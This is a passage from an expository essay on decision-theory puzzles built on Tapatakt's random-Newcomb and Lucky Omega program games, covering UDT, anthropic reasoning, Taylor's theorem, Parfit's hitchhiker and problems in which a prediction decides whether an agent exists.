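| The total winnings of all *N* players | $1,000,000 − $1,000/*N* |
| Its lead over one rival | −$1,000/*N* |

The effect on the total is nearly a full million dollars, however large the pool. With four programs, it is $999,750.

p2 came out better than p1 when judged by the effect on the lead over a rival, so the commenter suspected that Tapatakt's programmer really wanted to outscore other programs. Tapatakt replied that the programmer wants only the money that *b* gets, and that *a* gets nothing because it only determines what goes in the box.

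That reply is enough to defend the programmer's choice. The figures are the same because p1 and p2 draw on the same pool and get full boxes equally often, so their scores differ only by what they take. Two rivals would care about this difference because they are competing, whereas the programmer cares because she can submit either program.

### If Omega sometimes copies the submission

The programmer's advantage from two-boxing is so small that a slight change in how Omega chooses *a* reverses it. Suppose that with probability ε he deliberately runs the submitted program, and otherwise draws from P as before.

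When he copies the submission, p1 gets $1,000,000 and p2 gets $1,000, so p1 is ahead by $999,000. When he draws at random, p2 is ahead by $1,000/*N* on average. Submitting p1 is therefore better if

ε·999,000 > (1 − ε)·1,000/*N*,

which is the same as

ε/(1 − ε) > 1/(999*N*).

With four programs, (1,2) has a higher expected payoff than (2,2) if ε exceeds 1/3,997, or about 0.025%. If ε is 0.1%, for example, (1,2) has an expected payoff of $501,249.25 and (2,2) has $500,500. With a million programs, the threshold is about one in a billion. For a pool as large as Tapatakt's, p2 is the better choice only if the programmer is extremely confident that Omega doesn't copy submissions. A programmer who thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that Omega copied her code should submit p1.

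The threshold is low because p1 takes one box only when it receives equal numbers. That almost never happens in a random draw, so p1 loses almost no money by being ready for a copying Omega. A program that received no numbers would have to take one box in every game to get the same benefit. It would give up $1,000 each time and gain $1,000,000 with probability ε, which is worthwhile only if ε is above 1/1,000. If half the programs in P fill the box and ε is 1/1,000, such a program agrees with Omega's with probability 0.5005, which is Lewis's figure.

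*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* similarly argues that whether one-boxing is best in Newcomb's problem depends on what the player believes about the predictor's additional data. She prefers one box if she thinks the data make the predictor nearly omniscient, and both boxes if she doesn't expect them to reduce its uncertainty about her choice enough. In the random game, ε measures how much Omega's choice of program reflects the submission, with ε = 0 meaning not at all.

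Tapatakt's remark that Omega doesn't add the submission to P also matters. If he did add it, as one extra entry beside the existing *N*, he would run that entry with probability 1/(*N* + 1). This value of ε is always above the threshold, and p1 would be better than p2 by $998,000/(*N* + 1). Other small effects could outweigh the programmer's $1,000/*N* just as easily, such as the chance that anybody runs the program at all, which one commenter mentioned.

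### Tiny stakes

A commenter who had spent an hour on the post warned other readers that it wasn't worth the effort because the puzzle was about missing out on an "unfathomably small amount of money". Another estimated that $1,000/*N* was on the order of one dollar divided by 10^10^10^10^100.

This complaint is correct about the average loss, and no programmer would notice the difference between p1 and p2. But the conflict also arises in small pools. The programmer stands to lose $250 on average with four programs and $500 with two, and the three calculations disagree in the same way. For a program that has already received equal input, the amount at stake is $999,000 whatever the size of P.

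The draw can also favour some programs over others. If Omega draws p1 with probability *w*, and the submission doesn't affect *w*, then p2 is better than p1 by $1,000·*w*, which is $10 at *w* = 0.01. An Omega who strongly favours short programs could draw p1 fairly often, because p1 needs only a few instructions.

The impatient commenter also suspected that the original puzzle was needlessly complicated and that feeding programs their own numbers might not work. The critics found a real fault on this point.

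### Numbers too long to compare

P contains every suitable program that halts within *M* steps, and the number of such programs probably grows exponentially with *M*. Writing down a number that large takes space proportional to *M*. A program that compares two such numbers has to read both, and under many encodings it would run out of steps before it finished.

In that case, P doesn't contain p1. The programmer should still submit p2, since her formula holds for any pool, but the puzzle about the running program disappears because no program can detect that Omega drew it.

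Another critic objected that the numbers mean nothing to a program that doesn't know the numbering, whereas the point of Newcomb-like problems is to reason about how particular agents behave. Tapatakt answered that a program only needs to know whether Omega's program is the same as itself.

The fix is to give the program a message, either "a=b" or "a!=b", instead of two numbers. The sampled program always receives "a=b". Reading the message takes a few steps, no matter how many programs there are. The formula for the expected payoff and the three calculations stay the same.

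The new input also makes it possible to calculate *q*. Suppose the language lets anyone swap the outputs "take 1 box" and "take 2 boxes" throughout a program. This divides P into pairs of evil twins. Both twins receive the same message when Omega runs them, so exactly one takes one box, and *q* is 1/2. A programmer who submits p2 can therefore expect $501,000, as in the pool of four. This argument fails with the original numbers because the twins have different numbers, and their choices might depend on those numbers.

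*Lucky Omega Problem*, which Tapatakt calls a "later better version", uses the repaired input in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega accepts programs of up to 10^100 commands. If a program hasn't halted after 10^100 steps, he stops it and treats its output as empty, so the rules no longer need to exclude programs that run for too long. The submitted program receives "YES" if its source code is the same as the sampled program's and "NO" otherwise. The sampled program always receives "YES". The payoffs are again 3, 2, 1 and 0, and they go to the programmer.

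Her expected payoff is 1 + 2*q* − Pr(*b* cooperates), where *q* is now the probability that the sampled program cooperates on "YES". Her best submission is a program that never cooperates, which Tapatakt calls D. A program that cooperates on "YES" gets 2 points against its own copy, while D gets only 1 against its own. But if Omega draws D, the cooperative program gets at most 1, and if he draws the cooperative program, D gets 3.

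The follow-up also answers a commenter who asked why a program picked from P should have goals, since almost none would. In the new story, the programmer has solved about three million of Omega's problems and is tired of it. She writes a general-purpose agent that works out how to maximise her payoff in any problem it is given. For each new problem, she pastes in the text and submits the agent. This time she should have submitted D, but she submits the agent as usual, and it receives the input "YES".

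## What a program should output when told it faces its own copy

The programmer's agent in *Lucky Omega Problem* has received "YES", so it knows that Omega drew its exact code. The programmer gets 1 + 2·*a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are again the two programs' outputs (1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting). She would have done best to submit D, the program that never cooperates, but the agent is already running and must output something. Tapatakt considers four ways to choose, three of which lead to cooperation and one to defection.

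### What the agent can take for granted

The agent knows the rules of the game only because the programmer pasted them into its code. If the agent is the sampled program, that gives it little reason to believe them. Omega draws source code at random, so the rules written in a sampled program need not describe the game it is in. A surrounding program might also be running the agent's code and reversing its output. Tapatakt didn't intend either complication and adds some assumptions to remove them:

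- The programming language has a function that returns the source code of the program calling it, so the agent doesn't need a quine.
- Because of the weighted draw and the compact code, the agent is unlikely to be running inside another program, whether a larger one that contains its text or a shorter one that unpacks it.
- The rules pasted into the agent mention both of these features.
- The agent's utility equals the programmer's payoff if the game is the one described in its code. Otherwise, its utility is a constant.

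Under the last assumption, nothing the agent does in any other game would change its utility, so it doesn't have to estimate how likely it is to be in one. It still can't tell whether it is running as the sampled program or as the submitted one, and Tapatakt did intend that uncertainty.

D is still the programmer's best choice under the weighted draw. If *w* is the probability that Omega draws the agent's exact text, an agent that cooperates only when told "YES" earns the programmer an average of *w* points less than D does.

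### Arguments that agree in Newcomb's problem

People who recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem usually defend it in one of three ways, which Tapatakt set out in *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*.

According to the *precommitment* argument, nobody can foresee every situation and make a separate commitment for each, so it is better to make one general commitment to follow any commitment that would have been a good idea in advance. Committing to one-boxing before Omega's prediction would have been a good idea, so the player should take one box.

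Yudkowsky and Soares's *functional* argument is that the player should have her decision function return "one box", because Omega runs that function to make its prediction.

According to the *anthropic* argument, the player can't tell whether she is real or simulated if Omega's simulation is good enough. One-boxing costs her $1,000 if she is real and puts $1,000,000 in the box if she is simulated. If each is equally likely, one-boxing gains her $499,500 on average. This is ordinary causal reasoning, because the simulated player's choice causes Omega to fill the box.

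The three arguments also lead to the same answer in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver will take a traveller stranded in the desert to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. Under all three, he should pay, even though he is already safe by then. Tapatakt knew of no earlier problem in which they led to different answers.

### Four verdicts on "YES"

According to the anthropic argument, the agent should cooperate. Cooperating raises the programmer's payoff by 2 if the agent is the sampled program and lowers it by 1 if the agent is the submitted program. Tapatakt thinks the agent is probably the sampled program, so the expected effect is positive.

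The functional argument also favours cooperation. "YES" means that Omega drew the agent's code, so the agent's function determines the sampled program's move whichever run this is. It may also determine the submitted program's move. If it does, the programmer gains 2 points from the sampled program's cooperation and loses 1 from the submitted program's, for a net gain of 1 point.

A wider version of this argument, which Tapatakt calls the logical approach, includes every program that uses the same decision procedure, even if its text differs. Let *V* be the probability that Omega draws one of these programs, including the agent itself. If they all cooperate on "YES", the programmer's expected payoff rises by 2*V* − *w*. Since *V* is at least *w*, the gain is at least *w*. This calculation leaves out the evil twins of the previous section, programs that reverse the agent's decision, which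 would reduce the gain.

According to the precommitment argument, the agent should behave as the best program in its place would. That program is D, so the agent should defect.

| Argument | What it supposes to be different | What it holds fixed | Effect of cooperating on "YES" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | This run's output | The other run's output | +2 if sampled, −1 if submitted |
| Functional | The output of every run of this code | All other programs | +1 in a match |
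| Logical | The output of every program with this decision procedure | Unrelated programs | 2*V* − *w* before the draw |
| Precommitment | Which program the programmer submits | The pool and the draw | −*w* before the draw |

Under every argument for cooperating, the programmer should still have submitted D instead of the agent.

Tapatakt finds both answers odd. If the agent should cooperate, then D, which has no goals and does no reasoning, earns more on average than a perfect reasoner, even though nobody is trying to predict that particular reasoner. If the agent should defect, then its output can be logically tied to something that affects the payoff without giving it a reason to act on the tie.

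To make sense of the second possibility, Tapatakt tentatively suggests that a prediction matters strategically only if it shares a cause with the predicted behaviour. In Newcomb's problem, the player's code causes both Omega's prediction and the player's choice. In the Lucky Omega Problem, the programmer wrote one text and Omega drew the other, and they match by coincidence. The precursor proposal also lets programs defect when they match each other by coincidence.

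If the agent's code in fact outputs "defect", the functional argument also rests on a logical counterfactual. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate probabilities under such suppositions, and that it isn't obvious to him why they use them. We can avoid the logical counterfactual by supposing that the programmer had submitted a different file, but she already made that comparison between D and the agent, and it favours defection.

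### How likely the agent is to be the sampled program

Tapatakt's anthropic argument relies on "YES" being strong evidence that the agent is the sampled program. The sampled program always receives "YES", whereas the submitted program almost never does. But Omega also hardly ever draws the agent. If the agent knows that the programmer submitted it, it can compare the two possibilities as follows:

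| The agent runs as | Chance of this run | Chance of "YES" in this run | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The submitted program | 1 | *w* | *w* |
| The sampled program | *w* | 1 | *w* |

The two runs with "YES" are equally likely because whenever Omega draws the agent, the agent runs once in each role. "YES" therefore raises the probability that the agent is the sampled program from almost nothing to 1/2.

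The correction doesn't change the verdict. If the agent thinks it is the sampled program with probability *r*, cooperating changes the expected payoff by

2*r* − (1 − *r*) = 3*r* − 1,

which is positive whenever *r* is above 1/3. At 1/2, the gain is half a point. Each of the two runs makes the same calculation, so together they account for the full point in the functional argument.

In any game with payoffs *k* + *B*·*a* − *c*·*b*, the threshold is *c*/(*B* + *c*), which is below 1/2 because *B* is larger than *c*. In Newcomb's problem it is 1/1,001, so an agent that gives both roles the same probability should take one box.

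Tapatakt's near certainty would be justified if the agent didn't know that the programmer had submitted it. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of *s* to having been submitted. The chance that it runs as the submitted program and receives "YES" is then *s*·*w* instead of *w*, so its probability of being the sampled program is 1/(1 + *s*). This is close to 1 when *s* is small, as it would be if every program in a large pool took a turn as the submission. Even when *s* is 1, the probability is 1/2, which is still well above 1/3, so the agent cooperates for every value of *s*. *Anthropic Decision Theory* makes the related general point that agents with different rules for assigning such probabilities can still always make the same decisions.

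### Dai's UDT1.1

One commenter on *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* thought that updateless decision theory could already handle the case where a program's input is its own source code. The program should first work out the best response to every possible input, then look up the response to the one it received. Wei Dai named this method UDT1.1. Tapatakt replied that it was basically the precommitment argument, which recommends defecting.

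McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives formulas for both UDT1.1 and Dai's original theory, UDT1. An agent that follows UDT1 and receives input *x* calculates an expected utility for each possible output *y*:

EU(*y*) = the sum over all *E* of M(*x*, *y*, *E*)·U(*E*).

Here, *E* is a possible history of all the programs that make up the world, and U(*E*) is its utility. M(*x*, *y*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the algorithm were to return *y* on input *x*. UDT1.1 instead evaluates complete policies *f*:

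EU(*f*) = the sum over all *E* of M(*f*, *E*)·U(*E*).

It selects the policy with the highest value and outputs whatever that policy assigns to *x*.

Dai made the change because UDT1 can fail when two copies receive different inputs and win a prize only if their outputs differ. In his example, the inputs are 1 and 2, and the outputs are A and B. UDT1 has to assume something about how the copies' choices are related. If it assumes that they always match, A and B both have a value of zero. If it assumes that they always differ, A and B look equally good, and both copies may choose A by the same reasoning. UDT1.1 compares the four possible policies, two of which win the prize. Both copies break the tie the same way, so they pick the same policy, for example "A for 1, B for 2".

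The Lucky Omega Problem requires no such coordination between different inputs. The agent's output on "YES" matters only when Omega draws the agent's text, and its output on "NO" matters only when he doesn't. The best policy therefore combines the best output for each input, so UDT1 and UDT1.1 give the same answer, which depends on M.

McAllister defines M(*f*, *E*) as the probability of *E* if the algorithm were to implement *f*. When the two programs match, the sampled program runs the same algorithm, so it also implements *f*. On this reading, UDT1.1 cooperates when the input is "YES".

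A pool of four equally likely programs shows the difference. Each policy in the table is written as two letters, the output on "YES" followed by the output on "NO", with C for cooperating and D for defecting. In the middle column, the pool contains one program for each policy, and the programmer picks which to submit. In the right-hand column, three programs have the fixed policies CC, CD and DC. The fourth is the agent, which the programmer submits, and its policy applies wherever it runs.

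| Policy | Payoff from submitting this program | Payoff if the agent follows this policy everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 1.5 |
| CD | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| DC | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| DD | 2 | 2 |

Both columns compare complete policies before any input arrives. The programmer does best with DD, but an agent whose policy applies everywhere does best with CD, so evaluating complete policies is not enough to make an agent defect. The commenter's method leads to defection only if M also treats the sampled program's output as unaffected by *f*.

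M can't treat every other run of the algorithm in that way, since an updateless agent would then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Defenders of defection can reply that in Newcomb's problem Omega runs the program because it is the player's, whereas here he draws it by chance. But McAllister's formulas don't include that distinction, and Dai didn't specify how M works in enough detail to settle the matter.

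Another commenter offered Dai's two-copy game as an earlier case where the usual arguments lead to different answers. Someone pointed out in reply that the functional and anthropic arguments don't apply there, because no two runs of the program receive the same input.

### A theorem that seems to rule out the disagreement

Tapatakt noticed that the conflict between the updateless and anthropic verdicts seems to contradict an earlier result, and guessed that the problem doesn't meet one of that result's assumptions. The result is probably the one Jessica Taylor (2016) proved in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*.

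In a memoryless Cartesian environment, a game moves through a series of states. In each state, the agent chooses an action based only on what it observes in that state. Different states can produce the same observation, so the agent may not know which one it is in. If Omega simulates the agent, the simulation is another state in which the agent acts.

An updateless agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility at the start of the game. Taylor compares this agent with a causal agent that assigns probabilities by the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which a state is more probable the more often the agent expects to be in it. The causal agent asks which action would be best at one decision point if it followed its current policy at all the others. Taylor proved that if its current policy is one an updateless agent would pick, the causal agent will find no action better than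 the one the policy prescribes.

The proof changes the policy so that, on some observation, the agent takes action *c* slightly more often and action *d* slightly less often. The effect on expected utility is found by multiplying how often the agent visits each state that produces the observation by the advantage of *c* over *d* there, then adding the results. If the total is positive, the change improves the policy, so the original policy wasn't the best. The causal agent uses the same visit frequencies as weights, so it prefers *c* in exactly the same cases.

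In Dai's coin example, suppose Omega decides whether to pay the $10,000 on tails by simulating a player who sees heads and is asked for $100. A player who sees heads is equally likely to be real or simulated, so paying is worth $4,950 on average, which is also the value of a policy of paying before the coin is tossed. This player updates on seeing heads and still pays, as the updateless theory recommends.

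The theorem also holds for the Lucky Omega Problem, as long as both agents use the same model of it. If the agent acts in both roles, it visits each "YES" state with probability *w*. Cooperating then has value 2*w* − *w* = *w*, so both the updateless and the causal agent cooperate. If the sampled program is instead part of the environment and the agent controls only the submitted run, cooperating has value −*w*, so both agents defect.

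The apparent contradiction comes from using both models at once. In the anthropic argument, the agent might be the sampled run, whereas the precommitment argument replaces the submitted program and leaves the sampled one unchanged. Taylor's theorem assumes that a single policy acts at every decision point, and the programmer's choice of file violates that assumption.

The converse of the theorem is false, because a bad policy can also pass the causal agent's test. A commenter on *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a 2019 post about Taylor's theorem, gives the example of a driver who comes to two exits that look the same and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so he should never leave. But suppose his policy is always to leave. He must then be at the first exit, and if he drove on just this once,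 he would leave at the second and get nothing. The policy therefore passes the test even though it earns only half of what he would get by never leaving.

This weakness can't explain the conflict over "YES". Each run's contribution to the payoff doesn't depend on what the other run does, so an agent that might be in either role gains by cooperating under any policy, and defecting on "YES" fails the test.

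Caspar Oesterheld, commenting on Taylor's post, proved a similar result for evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. He paired it with a different rule for self-location, the self-sampling assumption. A program that follows both also cooperates on "YES", because cooperating is evidence that the identical program cooperates too, and two cooperators earn the programmer 2 points instead of 1.

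### The agent's evidence or the programmer's prior

The commenter on *Lucky Omega Problem* who blamed the puzzle on two similar statements thought the only remaining question was whether the agent should update and maximise the payoff given what it has learned, or maximise the expected payoff from the programmer's point of view.

The figures so far show that updating alone doesn't determine whether the agent should cooperate on "YES". The table gives the effect of cooperating with and without updating, under both views of what the agent's choice can change.

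| | Only the submitted run changes | Both runs change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | −*w* | *w* |
| After learning of the match | −1 | 1 |

In the Lucky Omega Problem, the agent's response to "YES" affects the payoff only if the programs match, at least if the response isn't linked to the behaviour of any other programs. Learning that the programs match therefore multiplies the effect by 1/*w* without changing its sign. Dai's coin is different because a player who pays on heads gains only on tails, so learning that the coin landed heads removes the reason to pay.

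If there are such links, updating can change the answer. For example, if evil twins cancel the agent's influence on the sampled program, cooperating has a value of −*w* before the draw. Once told "YES", the agent knows that Omega drew none of the twins, so cooperating gains a point. The commenter had also proposed the evil twin argument, and the two positions are consistent.

The same commenter gave an argument for each side. The agent has had the input "YES" since it came into existence, so it was never uncertain about its input. To ignore the update, it would have to construct a prior it never held and act on that. But the programmer would have preferred an agent that ignores the update, and would have written one if she had been more careful, so defecting would serve the purpose for which she built the agent.

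The commenter said the choice was "totally up for grabs" and that no hidden fact could settle it. They were inclined to update, since the programmer could have submitted a program that simply defects if she had wanted one. Another reader thought the precommitment answer was right and didn't see what was weird about it.

Somebody then asked the first commenter whether they would also refuse to pay in Dai's coin example. The commenter said it depended on the coin, since Omega can replace the toss with a mathematical statement whose truth the player doesn't yet know. They wouldn't pay over 1 + 1 = 2, but probably would over a sufficiently complex statement if Omega hadn't chosen it to exploit them. They identified strongly with their very recent self, who hadn't known the answer. That earlier self couldn't force them to pay, but if they never played along, it would have to put more effort into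 binding them. The agent has a programmer but no earlier self of this kind.

Supporters of updateless reasoning think an agent should use an observation to find its place in a policy that it chose for all situations together, not as a reason to forget everything else that might have happened. *UDT1.01* (2024) describes observations as "for locating yourself". The same post concedes that an agent at the start may be too ignorant to choose such a policy well. The number of possible policies also grows very fast. The agent in the Lucky Omega Problem has only four, but an agent with two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps has about 2^1,000.

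A commenter on Taylor's post warned that it would be circular to defend the policy that looks best at the start by saying it has the highest expected payoff at the start. The commenter gave other reasons for the policy, such as that an agent following it has no incentive to rewrite itself or to hide evidence from its future self.

Philosophers call this kind of stability dynamic consistency. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* defines it as the requirement that a plan is rational to choose in advance if and only if it is rational to carry out at each step. The plan "always defect" fails this requirement if the programmer is right to choose it but the running agent is right to cooperate. Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, holds that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one, as causal decision theory does in Newcomb's problem.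 This seems to count against the arguments for cooperating, since they all imply that the programmer should submit D.

But the agent itself might have no reason to switch. Suppose it could rewrite itself as D before receiving any input. If the sampled program had the same code, it would rewrite itself too. The programmer would then get 1 point from a match instead of 2, and the same as before from every other draw. An agent that takes this into account would keep its code. The programmer gains from D only because she can replace the submitted program without replacing the sampled one.

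## When a program's behaviour affects whether it is run

The calculations so far assume that the submitted program always plays. The commenter on *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* who asked why a program from P should have goals also questioned that assumption. If the program that chooses the boxes has the goal of making money, some procedure must have selected it. A program that is never selected to choose boxes earns nothing. The commenter concluded that this procedure matters, "far more so than anything the program might output".

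Tapatakt replied that the programmer made the selection when she wrote *b* and gave it the goal of making money. On this view, *b* plays whatever it outputs, so no further selection takes place. If the running program is the sampled one, its goal is to maximise what *b* earns only because Omega happened to draw a program with that goal.

The commenter answered that a running program can't rely on this. The player in Newcomb's original problem knows that her decision will earn her money, but a program in the random game doesn't know whether it is the sampled program, the submitted program or both. Each way of choosing the player creates a different problem with its own best strategy. If Omega runs the experiment once for every program, a program should take one box on equal input, though it gains very little. If programs that take one box on equal input are slightly less likely to play, it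 should take both boxes.

The programmer can ignore this objection under Tapatakt's rules, because she knows that her program will play. But under other rules, a program's behaviour could affect its chance of playing.

### Selection probability and payoff

Let *s* be a program's selection probability, here the chance that it gets to choose the boxes, and let *W* be its expected payoff if it is selected. If it gets nothing when it isn't selected, its overall expected payoff is *s*·*W*.

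Suppose a change in behaviour raises *W* by a fraction *g* and lowers *s* by a fraction *d*. The expected payoff becomes *s*·*W*·(1 + *g*)·(1 − *d*), which is lower than before if *d* exceeds *g*/(1 + *g*). This threshold does not depend on the original value of *s*. It is almost equal to *g* when *g* is small, so the change does harm if *s* falls by a larger fraction than *W* rises.

In the random game, a program that always takes both boxes has *W* = 1,000,000·*q* + 1,000, where *q* is the share of programs that fill the opaque box. If it took one box on equal input instead, in both roles, and no other program changed, *W* would rise by $999,000/*N*. For a large pool, the critical relative fall in *s* is therefore about

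999,000/(*N*·*W*) = 999/(*N*·(1,000·*q* + 1)).

| Share of programs that fill the box (*q*) | Payoff if run (*W*) | Critical relative fall in *s* |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | $1,000 | 999/*N* |
| 0.01 | $11,000 | 91/*N* |
| 1/2 | $501,000 | 2/*N* |
| Near 1 | $1,001,000 | 1/*N* |

The commenter put the threshold at 1,000/*N*. This is about right if hardly any programs fill the box, but 500 times too high if half of them do. The error understates the objection, since an even smaller effect on selection can outweigh the program's output.

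With a million programs and *q* = 1/2, one-boxing on equal input is worth about $1. If one-boxing also lowers *s* by 1% from a value near 1, it costs about $5,000. The gain and the loss balance when *s* falls by about two parts in a million.

The programmer's own comparison is even more sensitive to how likely each program is to play. For her, a program that always takes both boxes beats one that takes a single box on equal input by $1,000/*N*, which is a tenth of a cent in this pool. If programs that one-box on equal input were two parts in a billion more likely to play, she would do about equally well with either program.

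A program that has received equal input might consider only the draw that matched. It would then compare $1,000,000 with $1,000, so one-boxing would have to reduce *s* by more than 99.9% before two-boxing was better. The threshold is much higher because a lower *s* costs money in every draw, whereas one-boxing gains money only in the matching one. If one-boxing reduces *s* by 1%, the program should plan before the draw to take both boxes, but it would prefer to take one after learning of the match. In the Lucky Omega Problem, by contrast, learning of the match changed the answer only if the agent's output was linked to other programs.

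### When selection makes no difference

Selection doesn't change which behaviour is best if a program's chance of being run doesn't depend on that behaviour. If a power cut has a 10% chance of cancelling the game, every program's expected payoff falls by 10% and their ranking stays the same. Similarly, if Omega tests only how programs respond to unequal input, his test may affect what the programmer writes for unequal input, but it gives her no reason to change the response to equal input.

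The stakes are also smaller if a replacement plays for the same programmer. If the replacement has an expected payoff of *W*₀, hers is

*s*·*W* + (1 − *s*)·*W*₀ = *W*₀ + *s*·(*W* − *W*₀).

Suppose *W* is $501,000 and the replacement always takes one box, so *W*₀ is $500,000. Lowering *s* from 1 to 0.99 now costs $10 instead of $5,010. If the replacement always takes both boxes, *W*₀ equals *W* and lowering *s* costs nothing. For a program designed to maximise only its own winnings, the loss would still be the full $5,010, so it might act to get selected even when its programmer didn't care whether it was.

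### A ride out of the desert

Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller who reaches town only if the driver predicts that he will pay, is a familiar problem of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares set the fare at $1,000, the loss from being left to die at the equivalent of $1,000,000, and the driver's accuracy at detecting lies at 99%. Suppose she judges honest travellers equally well. If death in the desert counts as zero and a free ride as $1,000,000, then

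- a traveller who would pay can expect 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010;
- a traveller who would refuse can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

Refusing raises *W* by 0.1% but lowers *s* by about 99%. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing once the traveller has arrived, because paying can no longer help him. The driver therefore usually leaves followers of either theory behind. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* calls such situations "Parfitian filters", because they select for minds that pay even when paying brings no future benefit.

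The traveller exists before the driver judges him, so he could try to bind himself to paying, for instance by leaving his watch with her as security. In other problems the agent has no such opportunity, because its existence depends on the prediction.

### Prometheus and the two boxes

In *You're in Newcomb's Box*, a LessWrong post, Omega offers the player two boxes with $100 in each. The player may take both or only Box B. Omega then reveals that a god called Prometheus created the player from a blueprint for a human embryo. Prometheus used only the blueprints of people he guessed would take Box B alone in this situation. His guesses were very good but not perfect.

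The prediction doesn't affect what is in the boxes, only who gets to choose. Suppose Prometheus is right with probability *p*, and let *L* be the value of existing apart from the money in the boxes, with never existing counted as zero. Before Prometheus makes his guess, the two policies have these values:

- Taking only Box B: *p*·(*L* + 100)
- Taking both boxes: (1 − *p*)·(*L* + 200)

Taking only Box B is worth more than taking both boxes if *p* exceeds (*L* + 200)/(2*L* + 300). The threshold is 2/3 when *L* is zero and approaches 1/2 as *L* grows. If *L* is $1,000,000 and *p* is 0.99, taking only Box B is worth $990,099 and taking both is worth $10,002.

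Someone designing a person and wanting her to do well would make her a one-boxer. But the person at the boxes already exists and can get $200 instead of $100 by taking both. One commenter wrote, "once I exist I know I exist". Another commenter, ArisKatsaris, imagined that Prometheus created only people he expected to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. If he were right 99.99% of the time, about 10,000 people would mutilate themselves for every one who took the money. ArisKatsaris would still take the money, arguing that the relevant probability is how likely ArisKatsaris is to take it, not how likely one of Prometheus's creations is.

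The post's defenders could reply that this reasoning also supports two-boxing whenever the player can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a Newcomb problem with two transparent boxes, in which the predictor supplies the million only if she expects the player to leave the thousand when they see both boxes full. Functional decision theory recommends leaving the thousand. They consider this exactly equivalent to paying the driver, and suspect that people judge the two cases differently only because of how the stories are told.

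The timing of the prediction matters more to a causal decision theorist. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if a predictor relies on the player's DNA at birth, causal decision theory recommends two-boxing at any point after birth. Prometheus judged his creation as an embryo, before she could commit herself.

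### Could the player be part of the prediction?

Causal reasoning can still favour Box B, by the anthropic argument, if Prometheus makes his guess by running a simulation of the player. Suppose the simulation is perfect and she thinks she is equally likely to be simulated or real. If she is simulated, taking only Box B brings a real person into existence, who gets *L* + 100. If she is real, it costs her $100. On average, taking only Box B gains her

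(*L* + 100)/2 − 100/2 = *L*/2,

which is positive whenever *L* is. The remark "once I exist I know I exist" doesn't settle the matter here, because the simulated player would think the same thing.

Prometheus might instead use a simple genetic test that involves no simulation. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) gives a reason to doubt that such a test would be reliable, since a player could base her decision on anything, even on whether an obscure childhood friend's name had an odd number of letters. A reliable predictor would need a simulation so detailed that it amounted to another copy of her. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a player might have reason to identify with an accurate prediction even if nobody simulates her, because the prediction matches what she does.

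A predictor may also simulate the player only some of the time. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a predictor in Newcomb's problem tosses a coin. On heads, she decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, she simulates the player and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. Her prediction is right 75% of the time, so a one-boxer can expect $750,000 and a two-boxer $251,000.

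Philosophers disagree about how likely the player should think it is that she is in the simulation. "Halfers" leave the probability of tails at 1/2 and divide it between the two runs on tails, which gives 1/4. "Thirders" count expected runs, of which there are one on heads and two on tails, so the simulation's share is 1/3. Either probability is high enough to favour one-boxing. For a thirder, one-boxing gains

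$1,000,000/3 − $1,000·(2/3) ≈ $332,667

per run. There are 1.5 runs on average, and multiplying by 1.5 gives $499,000, exactly the difference between the two policies. With the halfer's probability, the same calculation gives only $373,875.

Cooper and colleagues show that no reasonable rule for assigning the probabilities this method uses always makes the best policy acceptable to causal decision theory if the prediction can jump abruptly as the player's chance of each action changes. For example, Prometheus might create every embryo with at least a 90% chance of taking only Box B, and no others.

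### Inheriting a decision from a parent

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a problem in which a father's decision takes the place of the prediction. The player is deciding whether to have children. Having them would certainly make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, she would probably not exist. The theory therefore recommends having them, and Schwarz objects that people who follow it live much worse lives than causal decision theorists.

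*Defending Functional Decision Theory* assigns a value of $1,000,000 to a life without children and $100,000 to a life with them. The player exists with probability 0.99 if the theory recommends having children and 0.01 if it doesn't. Having children is then worth 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000, and remaining childless is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

These figures depend on a close link between father and child. If the two probabilities are *p* and 1 − *p*, having children is better only when *p* exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. At 90%, having children is worth $90,000 while remaining childless is worth $100,000, so even a functional decision theorist should remain childless.

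A causal decision theorist with the same father exists whatever she decides, so she remains childless and gets the full $1,000,000. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* argues that the two players face different problems, because only the functional theorist's choice is linked to her father's. drnickbone's problem has the same imbalance, because Omega simulates a TDT agent whoever the player is. In a revised version of the father problem, the father follows whatever decision procedure his child follows. Functional decision theorists then exist and are miserable, while causal decision theorists almost never exist. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, the blogger Heighn counts this as a win for functional decision theory.

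One reader of *Defending Functional Decision Theory* objected that the player already exists and can be uncertain only about how many branches of the world contain her. Having children to increase that number makes sense only if she cares about those other branches, which the reader considered arguably a matter of preference. The programmer in a program game has a simpler reason to care about selection, because she loses money if her program doesn't play.

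### Choosing an act and choosing an agent

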